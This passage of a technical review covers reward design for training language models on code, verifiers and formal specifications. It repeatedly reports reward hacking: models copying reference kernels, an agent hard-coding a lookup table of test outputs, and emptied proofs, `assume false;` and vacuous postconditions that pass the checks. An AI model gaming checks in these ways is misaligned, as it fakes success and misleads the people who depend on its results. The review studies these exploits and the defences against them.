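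Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, applied the idea to GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Each task supplied a reference implementation in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and asked for a faster version in CUDA, a lower-level language for programming GPUs. The checker ran both on random inputs. A kernel whose outputs did not match earned nothing, while a matching one earned

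S = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time).

Early experiments used a seven-billion-parameter model, which often submitted the reference itself in some form. In one sample it called PyTorch's own function. In another it wrapped a faulty CUDA kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. In a third it defined its answer as an unchanged copy of the reference class. The outputs were correct in every case because the reference produced them.

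The scoring formula rewarded copying the reference more than writing a slower kernel that worked. A copy runs at the speed of the reference and earns 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, while a working kernel that the model wrote itself earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 if it runs at half that speed. Most of the small model's own kernels didn't work, so a copy was often the only attempt in its group to earn any reward. GRPO gives the only rewarded attempt in a group of 16 an advantage of about +3.87. Baronio and colleagues also explain that hacking appears when the task is too hard for the model, because normalization then amplifies the few attempts that score.

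The researchers responded with a stronger base model, QwQ-32B, and stricter rules. Until the rules were strict enough, the stronger model still used a subtler shortcut. When a task combined several operations, it rewrote the simple ones in CUDA and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. Under the stricter rules, any answer containing PyTorch's neural network functions, an error handler or the keyword `pass` received zero reward.

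The test harness also had a bug. It ran the reference first, and the new kernel's output could then be placed in the same memory, which still held the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the result could therefore pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first. They also tried giving partial credit for code that compiled or ran, but dropped it because the model began producing kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

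After these repairs, training raised the share of tasks for which the model found at least one correct kernel from 56 to 82 per cent. This was measured on 100 tasks outside the training set, with 16 parallel attempts per task and eight rounds of revision per attempt. The share of attempts that succeeded rose more, from 11 to 46 per cent. The best kernels went from 0.53 to 1.10 times the speed of PyTorch, counting failures as zero. The evaluation applied the same rules against copying, so the known exploits don't inflate these figures. "Correct" means only that a kernel matched the reference on random inputs of one fixed size.

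Baronio and colleagues had to reward speed explicitly because tests don't measure it. In *RLPF* (2026), a model trained on correctness alone wrote many correct programs, but 36.6 per cent of them were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0 per cent for a model whose reward included performance. The comparison used one random seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Rewarding runtime alone didn't solve the problem either, because runtime is informative only once a program is correct.

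### Visible tests and hidden tests

Measuring how much a high test score overstates a program's correctness requires a second set of tests that the model could not optimize against. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would.

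Zhao and colleagues used existing coding agents and did not train any models. The agents wrote programs, ran the visible tests and revised their work, while a search procedure chose which versions to develop further. Like training, selecting versions by test score favors whatever passes, but it leaves the model unchanged. The results therefore show which programs a test score selects, not which habits a model would learn from being rewarded for that score.

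In one experiment, OpenAI's Codex agent had to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program computed a fingerprint of its input, looked it up in the table and generated code that printed the saved output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table-based version because its visible score was higher.

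Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, the agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. On one database task, an agent wrote separate code for selecting, joining and grouping records. The program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. If a query joined an employee table to a department table and then grouped the result by a column from the department table, the grouping code couldn't find the column.

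The difference between the two scores measures how much the visible tests overstate how well a program works, whatever the reason. Zhao and colleagues define all of it as reward hacking, which is too broad. A program with ordinary bugs and no cheating will also show a difference, because the hidden tests are harder. If a program handles each feature correctly 95 per cent of the time, and each hidden test needs five features to work at once, it will pass about 77 per cent of the hidden tests, provided the errors are independent. The real C compiler had a difference of ten points without any cheating.

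The difference between visible and hidden test scores can be very large. Nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished strong models from weak ones, while the hidden scores varied sharply. The largest difference was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 percentage points among those with more than 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller differences, so the differences may also be smaller for models newer than those in the study, which included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

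Measurements of speed can mislead in the same way. In earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues report in an appendix, agents optimized kernels from KernelBench, which also supplied Kevin's training tasks. In 73.8 per cent of cases, the new kernel was faster when timed alone, but training a full model with it was no faster or failed. Kevin's average speedup of 1.10 also comes from timing kernels alone.

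Showing the agent better tests sometimes reduces the difference. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the difference on the SQL database task fell from 35 to 9 points. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Better tests mainly help an agent that could have combined the features but had no reason to.

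Even a large and well-established test suite can leave out an entire kind of behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler, and the tests used during its development included GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests for a C compiler and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. It did well on valid programs that combined several features, and almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as ones with a `break` statement outside any loop or a function call with too many arguments. The torture suite tests whether valid programs run correctly, so accepting invalid ones does not lower a compiler's score.

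## Training experiments with program verifiers when the specification is fixed

A model trained against a program verifier can't exploit gaps in a test suite, but it can still get reward without proving the original specification, either by weakening the specification or by assuming what it was supposed to prove. A model that does neither may get no reward for a long time, because complete proofs are rare at first. Ma and colleagues designed a graded reward to address both problems and compared it with simpler ones.

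### Grading an incomplete proof

The experiments used two tasks, both built from programs that already had proofs. In annotation repair, the model receives a specification and a correct implementation and must write the missing proof annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and must write the implementation as well. DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people, supplied 782 repair tasks and 750 code generation tasks. SWE-Proof supplied 257 repair tasks and 500 code generation tasks. Its specifications are much longer, with a median of 117 lines compared with 16 in DafnyBench.

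The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, run the program, check its work for forbidden changes, or submit an answer. It may submit several times, and only the best submission counts.

The reward starts from the verifier's list of errors. Before an attempt begins, the environment counts how many proof obligations of each kind the task involves. If N_c is that number for kind c, and e_c is the number of failures of that kind in the submission, the model's credit for the kind is

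r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c.

The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these credits over the kinds of obligation that occur in the task. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. If a task has three postconditions and two safety obligations, and a submission fails only one postcondition, its ratio is (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78. In annotation repair the code is already correct, so invariants get the weight of 1 instead.

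Fixing the counts in advance prevents a model from raising its score by adding obligations that are easy to prove. The annotation `invariant true`, for example, is trivial to prove but adds nothing to the ratio. The unequal weights serve a similar purpose, because with equal weights a program with trivial invariants and an unproved postcondition would score about as well as one whose postcondition was proved in a simple case.

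A specification doesn't list the intermediate facts that a proof needs. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues take these facts from a reference proof that the model never sees. They insert each annotation from the reference proof into the model's program as an assertion, called a hidden probe, and the verifier checks whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove it. For `Find`, one probe might be the claim that x does not occur before position i.

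The probes have to be separate assertions. A verifier assumes all of a loop's invariants when it checks that an iteration preserves them, so a probe inserted as an invariant would help to prove that same probe. When Ma and colleagues inserted probes as invariants, programs with only vacuous invariants passed most of them. With separate assertions, the pass rate fell by about two thirds. Ma and colleagues also discard any probe that holds without annotations, which leaves most DafnyBench repair tasks with no probes. The probes therefore add detail to the reward mainly on the harder tasks.

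### Why a partial proof earns more than a cheat

The score of a submission combines the ratio with the result of an audit:

s = Ω + 2 [verified and audit passed] − 1 [audit failed] − 3 [escape hatch used].

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The audit fails any submission that alters the specification and separately checks for escape hatches, such as `assume`, that let a claim go unproved. Without either violation, a complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and a partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies under an altered specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that uses an escape hatch scores −2 or lower. An agent that never submits scores −1.5, because without that penalty, models increasingly failed to submit early in training.

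Two logged episodes show how the formula scores submissions. In the first, the model had to supply the annotations for a method that collects the even numbers in an array into a list. One submission lacked an invariant stating that every even number seen so far was in the list. The verifier discharged 60 per cent of its proof obligations by weight, and it scored 0.6. The next submission was practically empty, and the verifier accepted it because it left nothing to prove. Its obligation ratio was 0.4 and it failed the audit, so it scored −0.6. The model then restored the program, added the missing invariant and scored 3.0.

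In the other episode, the specification was impossible to meet. It required a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y exceeds x by more than 2, but no such number exists when x is 4 and y is 8. The model explained this in a comment and wrote `assume false;`, and the verifier reported success. The audit found both the assumption and a missing method heading, so both penalties applied and the score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

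Suppose four attempts at one problem earned these four scores. The table shows each attempt's advantage under GRPO, first with this score as the reward and then with the verifier's verdict as the only reward.

| Submission | Verifier's verdict | Score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from the verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | Accepted | 3.0 | +1.39 | +0.58 |
| Honest partial proof | Rejected | 0.6 | +0.28 | −1.73 |
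| Emptied program | Accepted | −0.6 | −0.28 | +0.58 |
| `assume false;` | Accepted | −3.0 | −1.39 | +0.58 |

With the verdict alone, the honest partial proof would be the only attempt that training discouraged.

Before training, between 10 and 45 per cent of DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. Some of these were not attempts to cheat, because rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop also fails an annotation repair task. With training, the largest model's failure rate fell almost to zero. The audit finds escape hatches by searching for known constructs, so a submission that passes could still contain one that the search doesn't cover.

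### Results with graded and binary rewards

In the code generation runs, Ma and colleagues added a second model, a proof specialist that they had trained to repair annotations and then frozen. It rewrote the annotations in each submission without changing the implementation, and the agent received the higher of the scores for the original and rewritten versions.

Training the largest model, which had 35 billion parameters, with a graded reward and a specialist raised its share of verified programs from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on 124 held-out DafnyBench code generation tasks. The share reached only 71.0 per cent with a binary reward, which was 1 for a verified program that passed the audit and 0 for anything else. The specialist doesn't explain this difference of 28 programs, because the binary run also had one and the graded reward reached 88.7 per cent without one.

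On annotation repair, the graded reward worked only slightly better than the binary one. The model started at 67.4 per cent and reached 76.7 per cent with the graded reward and 75.2 per cent with the binary one, a difference of two programs out of 129.

Ma and colleagues attribute the graded reward's advantage to groups in which every attempt fails, where a binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from. This explanation is incomplete, because the model began with nearly the same success rate on both tasks. If all code generation problems had been equally hard, almost every group of eight would have contained a success. The benefit must come from something the average success rates don't show, perhaps a set of hard problems that the model almost never solved. The explanation fits annotation repair on SWE-Proof better, where the model's success rate rose from 3.1 per cent to 68.8 per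 cent. At the starting rate, about 78 per cent of groups would contain no success if the problems were equally hard. But the comparison with a binary reward covers only DafnyBench.

After supervised training on the reference proofs, the model scored 53.2 per cent on code generation and 60.9 per cent on repair, which was worse than with no training. The proofs show only finished answers, while most of the agent's work is responding to error messages. Supervised training on whole sessions, including failed attempts and corrections, might have done better.

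Every model improved on DafnyBench, though the smaller ones remained far behind:

| Model size (parameters) | Annotation repair, before → after (%) | Code generation, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 10.5 → 22.6 | 13.9 → 27.0 |
| 4 billion | 26.6 → 51.6 | 43.4 → 52.5 |
| 8 billion | 38.7 → 53.2 | 43.4 → 53.3 |
| 14 billion | 36.3 → 51.6 | 41.8 → 50.0 |
| 35 billion | 67.4 → 76.7 | 66.1 → 93.5 |

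The models in the last two rows differ in more than size. The 35-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer generation with a different architecture, and it made eight attempts per problem in training instead of four. On SWE-Proof, no smaller model ever repaired more than 3.4 per cent of the held-out programs.

The largest model did better when it had to write the code as well as the proof, perhaps because it could choose code that was easy to prove. The exercise with the impossible specification also included two requests for a method that returns n². The model wrote a loop with three invariants for the first and returned `n * n` for the second, which needed no annotations. Claude Opus 4.7, tested without this training, verified 97.6 per cent of the code generation tasks and 95.4 per cent of the repair tasks, so the trained model's remaining weakness is mostly in writing proofs for code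 it didn't choose.

These figures are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues tested each run on the held-out tasks every five steps and reported the best score. The main runs lasted 110 to 185 steps, so each result is the highest of more than twenty scores. The binary run benefited in the same way, and this kind of luck is unlikely to produce a gap of 28 programs, though it could easily produce a gap of two.

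Tests on other benchmarks avoid this problem because those benchmarks were not used to choose the checkpoint. On Dafny versions of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the share of verified programs rose from 67.9 to 92.4 per cent. On versions for Verus, which was not used in training, the number of verified programs rose from 16 to 34 out of 93 (17.2 to 36.6 per cent). The trained model still had trouble with the unfamiliar format, and 70 per cent of its turns contained no action that the environment could carry out. It repaired annotations in 11 of 84 Verus programs, up from 8 before training, a difference that could be due to chance.

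### From a verified program to a working patch

On SWE-Proof code generation, the share of verified programs rose from 56.3 to 100 per cent. These programs are separate from the projects' own code, so the result's value to users depends on how closely the programs correspond to that code.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) started from 500 real bug reports and feature requests with known solutions. For each one, an AI agent that could see the developers' solution wrote a specification of the required behavior. It then translated the code from before and after the developers' change into a language with a verifier. The new version had to pass verification and the old one had to fail. Where the new code called functions that the developers had not changed, the agent replaced them with axioms (statements the verifier accepts without proof) and tested these against the real functions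 on many inputs.

One task concerns a bug in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. It cut off parts of some histograms because it computed the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The specification requires bounds that contain every point and touch a point on each side. A model can prove that a small program computes such bounds and still leave Matplotlib broken, for example by editing a function that histograms don't use. Ma, Mikek and colleagues say that a verified program leads to a working patch only if the program and the patch are equivalent, and they assume that they are.

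Ma and colleagues tested the connection by asking their trained model for a verified Nagini program and a patch to the project. The reward for the patch was the fraction of failing tests that it fixed, minus the fraction of passing tests that it broke, plus 3 if it fixed every failing test and broke no passing ones. The model never saw these tests. The program and the patch had separate scores, which could come from different submissions, and the reward did not compare the two.

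With the specialist's help, the share of patches that passed the hidden tests rose from 59.6 to 72.5 per cent, and the share of programs that verified rose from 76.1 to 88.1 per cent. These two best results come from different checkpoints. At the checkpoint with the best patches, programs verified in 95 of the 109 tasks (87.2 per cent) and patches passed in 79, so in at least 16 tasks the model proved its program correct but failed to fix the project. There were at least 18 such tasks before this stage of training, so the gap between the two skills hardly changed.

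The experiment also doesn't show that writing proofs helps a model write patches. The reward came partly from the hidden tests, and training on those tests might have improved the patches just as much without any proofs. Checking this would require a training run that rewarded only the patches.

Without the specialist, the patch success rate started at 62.4 per cent, peaked at 68.8 and ended at 63.3, with no clear trend. It isn't clear why a specialist that only rewrites proofs would improve patches. The specialist may have made verification easier, so that differences in reward between attempts depended more on the patch. Each version had only one training run, and a single evaluation of 109 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points, so more runs are needed to establish whether the difference is real.

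Passing the hidden tests is an imperfect measure of success. In *SWE-Proof*, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 passed them on 85.0 per cent of tasks without special help. Language-model auditors then looked for inputs on which its patches behaved differently from the developers' solutions. Only 58.2 per cent of the tasks had a patch that passed the tests and showed no such difference. Some of the differences may be harmless, but the 72.5 per cent above probably includes faulty patches too.

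Giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification and a verifier raised its test success to about 95 per cent. Telling it only which functions and files to change raised it to 88.2 per cent, so the content of the specification mattered. The proof seems to have mattered less for passing tests, because a structured English version of the specification, with no verifier, reached 97.8 per cent. However, only 80.0 per cent of tasks with the English version survived the auditors' search. With the formal specification, about 94 per cent passed a different check, in which the program had to verify and a panel of language models had to agree that the patch matched it. This suggests verification helps on inputs the tests miss, although the two checks aren't directly comparable.

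### Training on problems the system invents

Verified programs with good specifications are scarce. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, therefore had one language model, the proposer, write new specifications for another, the solver, to meet. The proposer is given example specifications labelled by difficulty. The solver makes ten attempts to write a Rust program and proof for each new specification, and Verus checks them. The new problem is labelled easy if at least 80 per cent of attempts pass, hard if some but fewer than 20 per cent do, and impossible if none do.

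The solver cannot change the specification it receives, but no person has checked that specification. This matters less than it would for a user's program, because an invented problem has no intended behavior beyond its specification. A specification that is too weak makes the exercise easy. The system filters out malformed specifications, which were more than half of the distinct ones. The filter wouldn't catch a specification with contradictory preconditions, which any program would satisfy.

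Wilf and colleagues trained the solver, a three-billion-parameter model, by expert iteration, using at most one verified solution per problem. They avoided GRPO because Verus rejects some correct programs, and GRPO would then push the model away from those programs. The concern is reasonable, though Ma and colleagues' results show that GRPO can work with an incomplete verifier.

Wilf and colleagues started the system from 274 specifications and tested it on two other sets, averaging the results over five runs. On 78 basic programming problems, it solved 25.3 per cent at the first attempt, compared with 11.0 per cent for expert iteration on the original specifications alone. On 85 functions from HumanEval, the figures were 16.2 and 11.0 per cent. They report larger gains when the system started from the test specifications, up to 36.8 per cent compared with 3.8, but those gains reflect practice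 on the test problems rather than transfer to new ones.

Without the verifier, the solver trained on all its attempts, right or wrong, and its success rate fell to 11.3 per cent on the basic problems and 7.8 per cent on HumanEval. It did no better with thousands of extra problems than with the original 274 alone. With the verifier, increasing the number of new problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised success on the basic problems from 21.8 to 32.0 per cent. Success on HumanEval didn't improve, so more invented problems help only if they resemble those the solver is meant to solve.

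Wilf and colleagues describe Verus's verdict as a training signal that a model cannot exploit, which is true only if the solver's answers contain no statements that bypass verification. One such statement is `assume(false)`, which their own filter for specifications uses in a dummy function so that Verus accepts it without a real implementation.

### Existing code as the specification

Compiler optimization has an advantage over all these tasks because the specification already exists. Optimized code should do what the original code does, only faster. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this specification to train a three-billion-parameter model on LLVM IR, the intermediate language of a widely used family of compilers. The checker was Alive2, which uses an SMT solver to determine whether two pieces of LLVM IR are equivalent.

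The model had to imitate and then improve on `instcombine`, a hand-written part of LLVM that replaces short sequences of instructions with simpler ones. One test function stored two zeros in memory and read them back together as a single number. `instcombine` kept the memory operations, while the trained model reduced the function to returning 0.

For most of the training, the reward was

r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b,

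where t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent to the original, and m is 1 if it also matches the output of `instcombine` exactly. The last term, b, measures textual similarity to that output on a scale from 0 to 1. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore earns between 1 and 2, an equivalent one at least 2, and an exact match 4.

A model can pass an equivalence check by returning the original code. Under this formula, a copy always earns at least 2, more than a wrong answer. On 4,386 test functions, Alive2 accepted 73.2 per cent of the untrained model's answers, but copies made up 56.8 per cent of all answers, so only 16.4 per cent were accepted and changed the code. After training, Alive2 accepted 89.9 per cent, and only 1.5 per cent were copies. The extra reward for resembling `instcombine` reduced the incentive to copy, and the last stage of training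 removed it by giving no reward unless the new code was both equivalent and faster.

GRPO alone produced a model that was right only 50.1 per cent of the time, so Fang and colleagues collected its mistakes and Alive2's error messages for them. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model by imitation to write an attempt, predict the error message and correct the code. GRPO improved this model's accuracy first and its speed afterwards.

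The final model's code had an estimated speedup of 2.30 over unoptimized code, against 2.39 for `instcombine`. The model's version was faster than `instcombine`'s on 20.1 per cent of functions and slower on 22.6 per cent. Taking the better version of each function gave a 17 per cent improvement over `instcombine` alone. These comparisons use sums of estimated instruction costs, not measured running times.

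This case suits a verifier because the original code defines the correct result for every input, so nobody has to turn an intention into a formal specification. The remaining goal, speed, is easy to score automatically. A failed check also does little harm, because the compiler can keep the original code. *LLM-VeriOpt* does this whenever Alive2 rejects an answer or cannot decide, so the model's mistakes can make the code slower but not incorrect, provided that Alive2 is right.

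That safeguard doesn't depend on using the verifier in training. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) uses Alive2 only to screen a fine-tuned model's output and provide feedback for retries. The model produced equivalent code more consistently than one without fine-tuning, but it did not outperform Wyvern, an existing optimizer based on hand-written rules. Even without a proof of equivalence, the original code can supply the expected outputs for tests. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a model whose code passed the tests for 96.0 per cent of programs and ran 1.47 times as fast as a standard compiler's optimized output. Those tests cover only selected inputs, so the 96.0 per cent is not comparable with Alive2's 89.9 per cent.

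Fang and colleagues also chose functions that suit the checker. They kept only those that were short enough for the model and whose `instcombine` output Alive2 could prove correct. Alive2 checks only a limited number of passes through a loop, and they found that it gave the wrong result on a couple of test functions. Optimizations that restructure loops would expose this weakness far more often.

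Equivalence also preserves any bug in the original code, so it would be the wrong requirement for the tasks in SWE-Proof, where the patch has to fix a bug.

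## Training experiments with weak or model-written specifications

Fang and colleagues could use existing code as their specification, and Ma and colleagues started from programs that already had proofs. But most programming problems come with only an English description and perhaps some tests, so researchers who want thousands of training tasks often have language models write the specifications, some of which are too weak.

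Tan encountered this problem when training a seven-billion-parameter model. The data were Dafny versions of programming problems from APPS, taken from the Vericoding benchmark, with 618 used for training and another 265 for validation. Each prompt gave a description in English, a specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. The reward was 1 for a program that built and verified, 0.1 for one that built but didn't verify, and 0 for anything else.

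GRPO raised the mean validation reward from 0.022 to 0.581, though the reward fell to 0.539 by the end of training. The thesis's abstract gives the first two figures as percentages, but the reward is a staged score, not the share of programs that verified. A score of 0.581 means that between 53 and 58 per cent of programs verified, depending on how many of the rest built without verifying. The starting score is more ambiguous, because it would also be 0.022 if 22 per cent of the programs built and none verified.

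### Two programs that verified

Tan then read the model's answers to five validation prompts, which the system had logged at every checkpoint. The answers had become short and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. This was the answer to a task called Cowbell Packing:

```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  // specification, supplied with the task
  requires ValidInput(n, k, L)
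  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;    // the model's whole program
}
```

The verifier correctly accepts this program, because the specification requires only a non-negative result. As with a compile reward, the trivial answer is also the safest way to get the full reward.

In a second task, about the area of a farm, the specification gave the solution away:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
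  // helper, supplied with the task
  requires ValidFarmDimensions(a, b)
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

// the method to fill in
method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  requires ValidFarmDimensions(a, b)
  // the next clause names the helper
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);    // the model's whole program
}
```

Unlike the cowbell program, this one may well give the right answer, but the reward overstates the model's skill because the helper function already does the calculation. Training on such tasks teaches a model to look for a function to call, which won't help with a problem that doesn't include one.

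Tan calls both cases specification hacking. The reward included a check against cheating, which compared the preconditions and postconditions in each submission with those in the task and searched for constructs such as `assume false`. Both programs passed because the model had not changed a clause or used a forbidden construct. The fault was in the original tasks, so the stricter audit that Ma and colleagues used would have passed them too.

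Five prompts are enough to show that specification hacking happened and was not visible in the rising reward curve, but too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from it.

### Filtering the tasks

To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on how difficult the task was, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed the filter, including 29 per cent of those from APPS and 58 per cent of the rest, so APPS, the source for the first experiment, was probably unusually poor. However, the filter also removed tasks whose only fault was being too easy, and every rating came from the same language model.

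Training on the filtered tasks went much worse. The mean validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Reward on the training tasks also fell over those last 30 steps, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. A model whose programs always built but never verified would score 0.1, so the model could have reached its final score without producing any verified programs.

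Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more faithful but also sparser, since the model now failed on most tasks and GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results. This is plausible, but the second run also added tasks from seven other sources and required a different output format, so the drop in reward doesn't measure how much of the earlier score came from hacking.

In the last experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. Training raised the share of tasks the model verified within four attempts from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. The abstract reports a rise in the verified pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, but these figures aren't comparable. The 9.7 is the staged score of 0.097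 from the previous run, in which a seven-billion-parameter model had one attempt.

Little of this improvement came from learning to repair programs using error messages. In 320 logged validation episodes, the model produced 90 verified programs, 87 of them on the first attempt. The first attempt failed in the other 233 episodes, and the model recovered in only 3 of them. In the training logs, the model later gave empty or nearly empty answers in just over half of the episodes that began with a failure.

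### When the model writes the specification

A model can also learn to write the specifications. In one version of this task, the model receives a working program and writes its preconditions, postconditions and proof annotations. Passing the verifier is a poor test of the result because the postcondition `ensures true` always passes. The verifier checks that the specification permits everything the program does, and `true` permits everything. It doesn't check that the specification is complete, meaning that it rules out results the program never produces.

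In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) measured how far models exploit this. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write reference specifications for about 20,000 Dafny programs, most of them translated from Python. They trained models of several sizes to imitate some of the references, then applied GRPO with one of two rewards. The first depended only on whether the output compiled and verified. The second added credit for a specification at least as strong as Claude's. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of outputs that verified, then the percentage whose specification was at least as strong as the reference.

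| Model size (parameters) | After imitation only | Verifier reward | Verifier reward plus comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

With the verifier reward, the smallest model's output passed verification as often as the largest model's, but only about a fifth of its specifications were as strong as Claude's. The models had learned to leave out anything hard to prove and to add clauses that are always true, such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111` or conditions ending in `|| true` ("or true").

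The comparison consists of two further proofs in Dafny. The reference precondition must imply the model's precondition, so that the model's specification covers at least the same inputs. On those inputs, the model's postcondition must imply the reference postcondition, so that the reference also allows every result the model's specification allows. A specification that passes both checks can be stronger than the reference, so the model isn't limited to copying Claude.

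Yan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a method that searches an n-by-n grid for the letter p and returns its position, or (−1, −1) if there isn't one. The model trained with the verifier reward wrote a specification that requires only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than n. The model trained with the comparison wrote one that says (−1, −1) means the grid contains no p, and that if neither coordinate is −1, the position contains a p. Yan and colleagues call this second specification strictly stronger than the reference, which assumes that the grid always contains a p. As printed, however, it permits (−1, 5), because neither clause applies when only one coordinate is −1. The reference forbids that result.

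### Testing a specification with wrong answers

The comparison reward is also all or nothing, so it does not reward a model for improving on a specification that already matches a weak reference. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference stated only that if the method returns true, such an item exists, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. A model trained with a comparison reward added that the method returns true when the first item matches. This specification was stronger than the reference and received the full reward, although it left out matches later in the list.

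SpecRL replaces the reference specification with tests. A language model proposes inputs for the program, the system runs the program to get the correct outputs, and the model then suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might permit. One example is a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The correct output for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is 5, and the wrong outputs include 3, 14 and 100. For an empty array, they include 99. A specification that only requires the result for a nonempty array to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but permits the other three. Also requiring that result to be one of the elements rules out 14 and 100, but ruling out 99 takes a clause about empty arrays.

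The reward is 0.05 for output in the right format, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. The weak specification above would earn 0.625, and a complete one would earn 1. With these rules alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but didn't verify would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward for empty specifications such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, or for submissions that use `assume` or change the program.

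They tested the method on 232 long Dafny programs that were not used in training. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of first attempts that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4 per cent. The average share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 18.2 to 24.3 per cent, so the specifications still accepted most wrong outputs on average. When they trained the same model with a comparison reward like that of Yan and colleagues, the rejection rate fell slightly, to 17.6 per cent. For GPT-5.1, a much larger general-purpose model, 11.1 per cent of first attempts verified and 19.6 per cent of wrong outputs were rejected.

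Stronger specifications may also have helped more programs pass verification. When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called method's specification, not its code, so a weak specification can make a correct caller impossible to verify.

The reward needs both the verifier and the tests. For a smaller model, removing the tests from the reward lowered the rejection rate from 22.2 to 19.1 per cent. Removing the reward for verification raised it to 29.4 per cent, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning began. The tests aren't enough by themselves because the postcondition `ensures false` rejects every wrong output, but also every right one.

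These tests check a specification against the program, not against what the user wanted. Suppose `Find` had a bug and returned the last position of x instead of the first. For the array [3, 5, 3] and x = 3, it would return 2. SpecRL would treat 2 as correct and might include 0, the answer the user wanted, among the wrong outputs, so the specification with the highest reward would require `Find` to return the last position.

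### From a description to a specification

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from the description. Its models receive a problem in English, its input constraints and some test cases, and write a specification in Lean without seeing a program. The reward has to test that specification, which can be hard in Lean. For example, it is natural to define a shortest route as one for which no other route is shorter, but Lean can't check this by trying every route if there are infinitely many. Earlier systems turned each test case into a theorem and searched for a proof.

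AUXSPEC has the model write the postcondition twice, once as a plain statement of what makes a result correct and once in a form that Lean can run. A theorem states that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. The system tests the runnable version on correct outputs from known solutions, which it should accept, and on incorrect outputs, which it should reject. Wang and colleagues did not prove the theorem during training, to save time. They later checked one accepted specification for each test problem their two final models had solved, and proved the theorem for 99.2 per cent of these specifications.

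An output that passes every stage earns 1, apart from a few correct but undesirable forms that earn less. Otherwise the reward depends on the first stage that the output fails:

| Stage | Reward for failing here |
|---|---|
| The output has the right format | 0 |
| It compiles | 0.1 |
| It passes the tests | 0.2 |
| Its tests match the ones supplied | 0.1 |
| The specification describes a correct answer instead of giving an algorithm for it | 0.1 |
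| Language-model judges find it faithful and complete | 0.4 |

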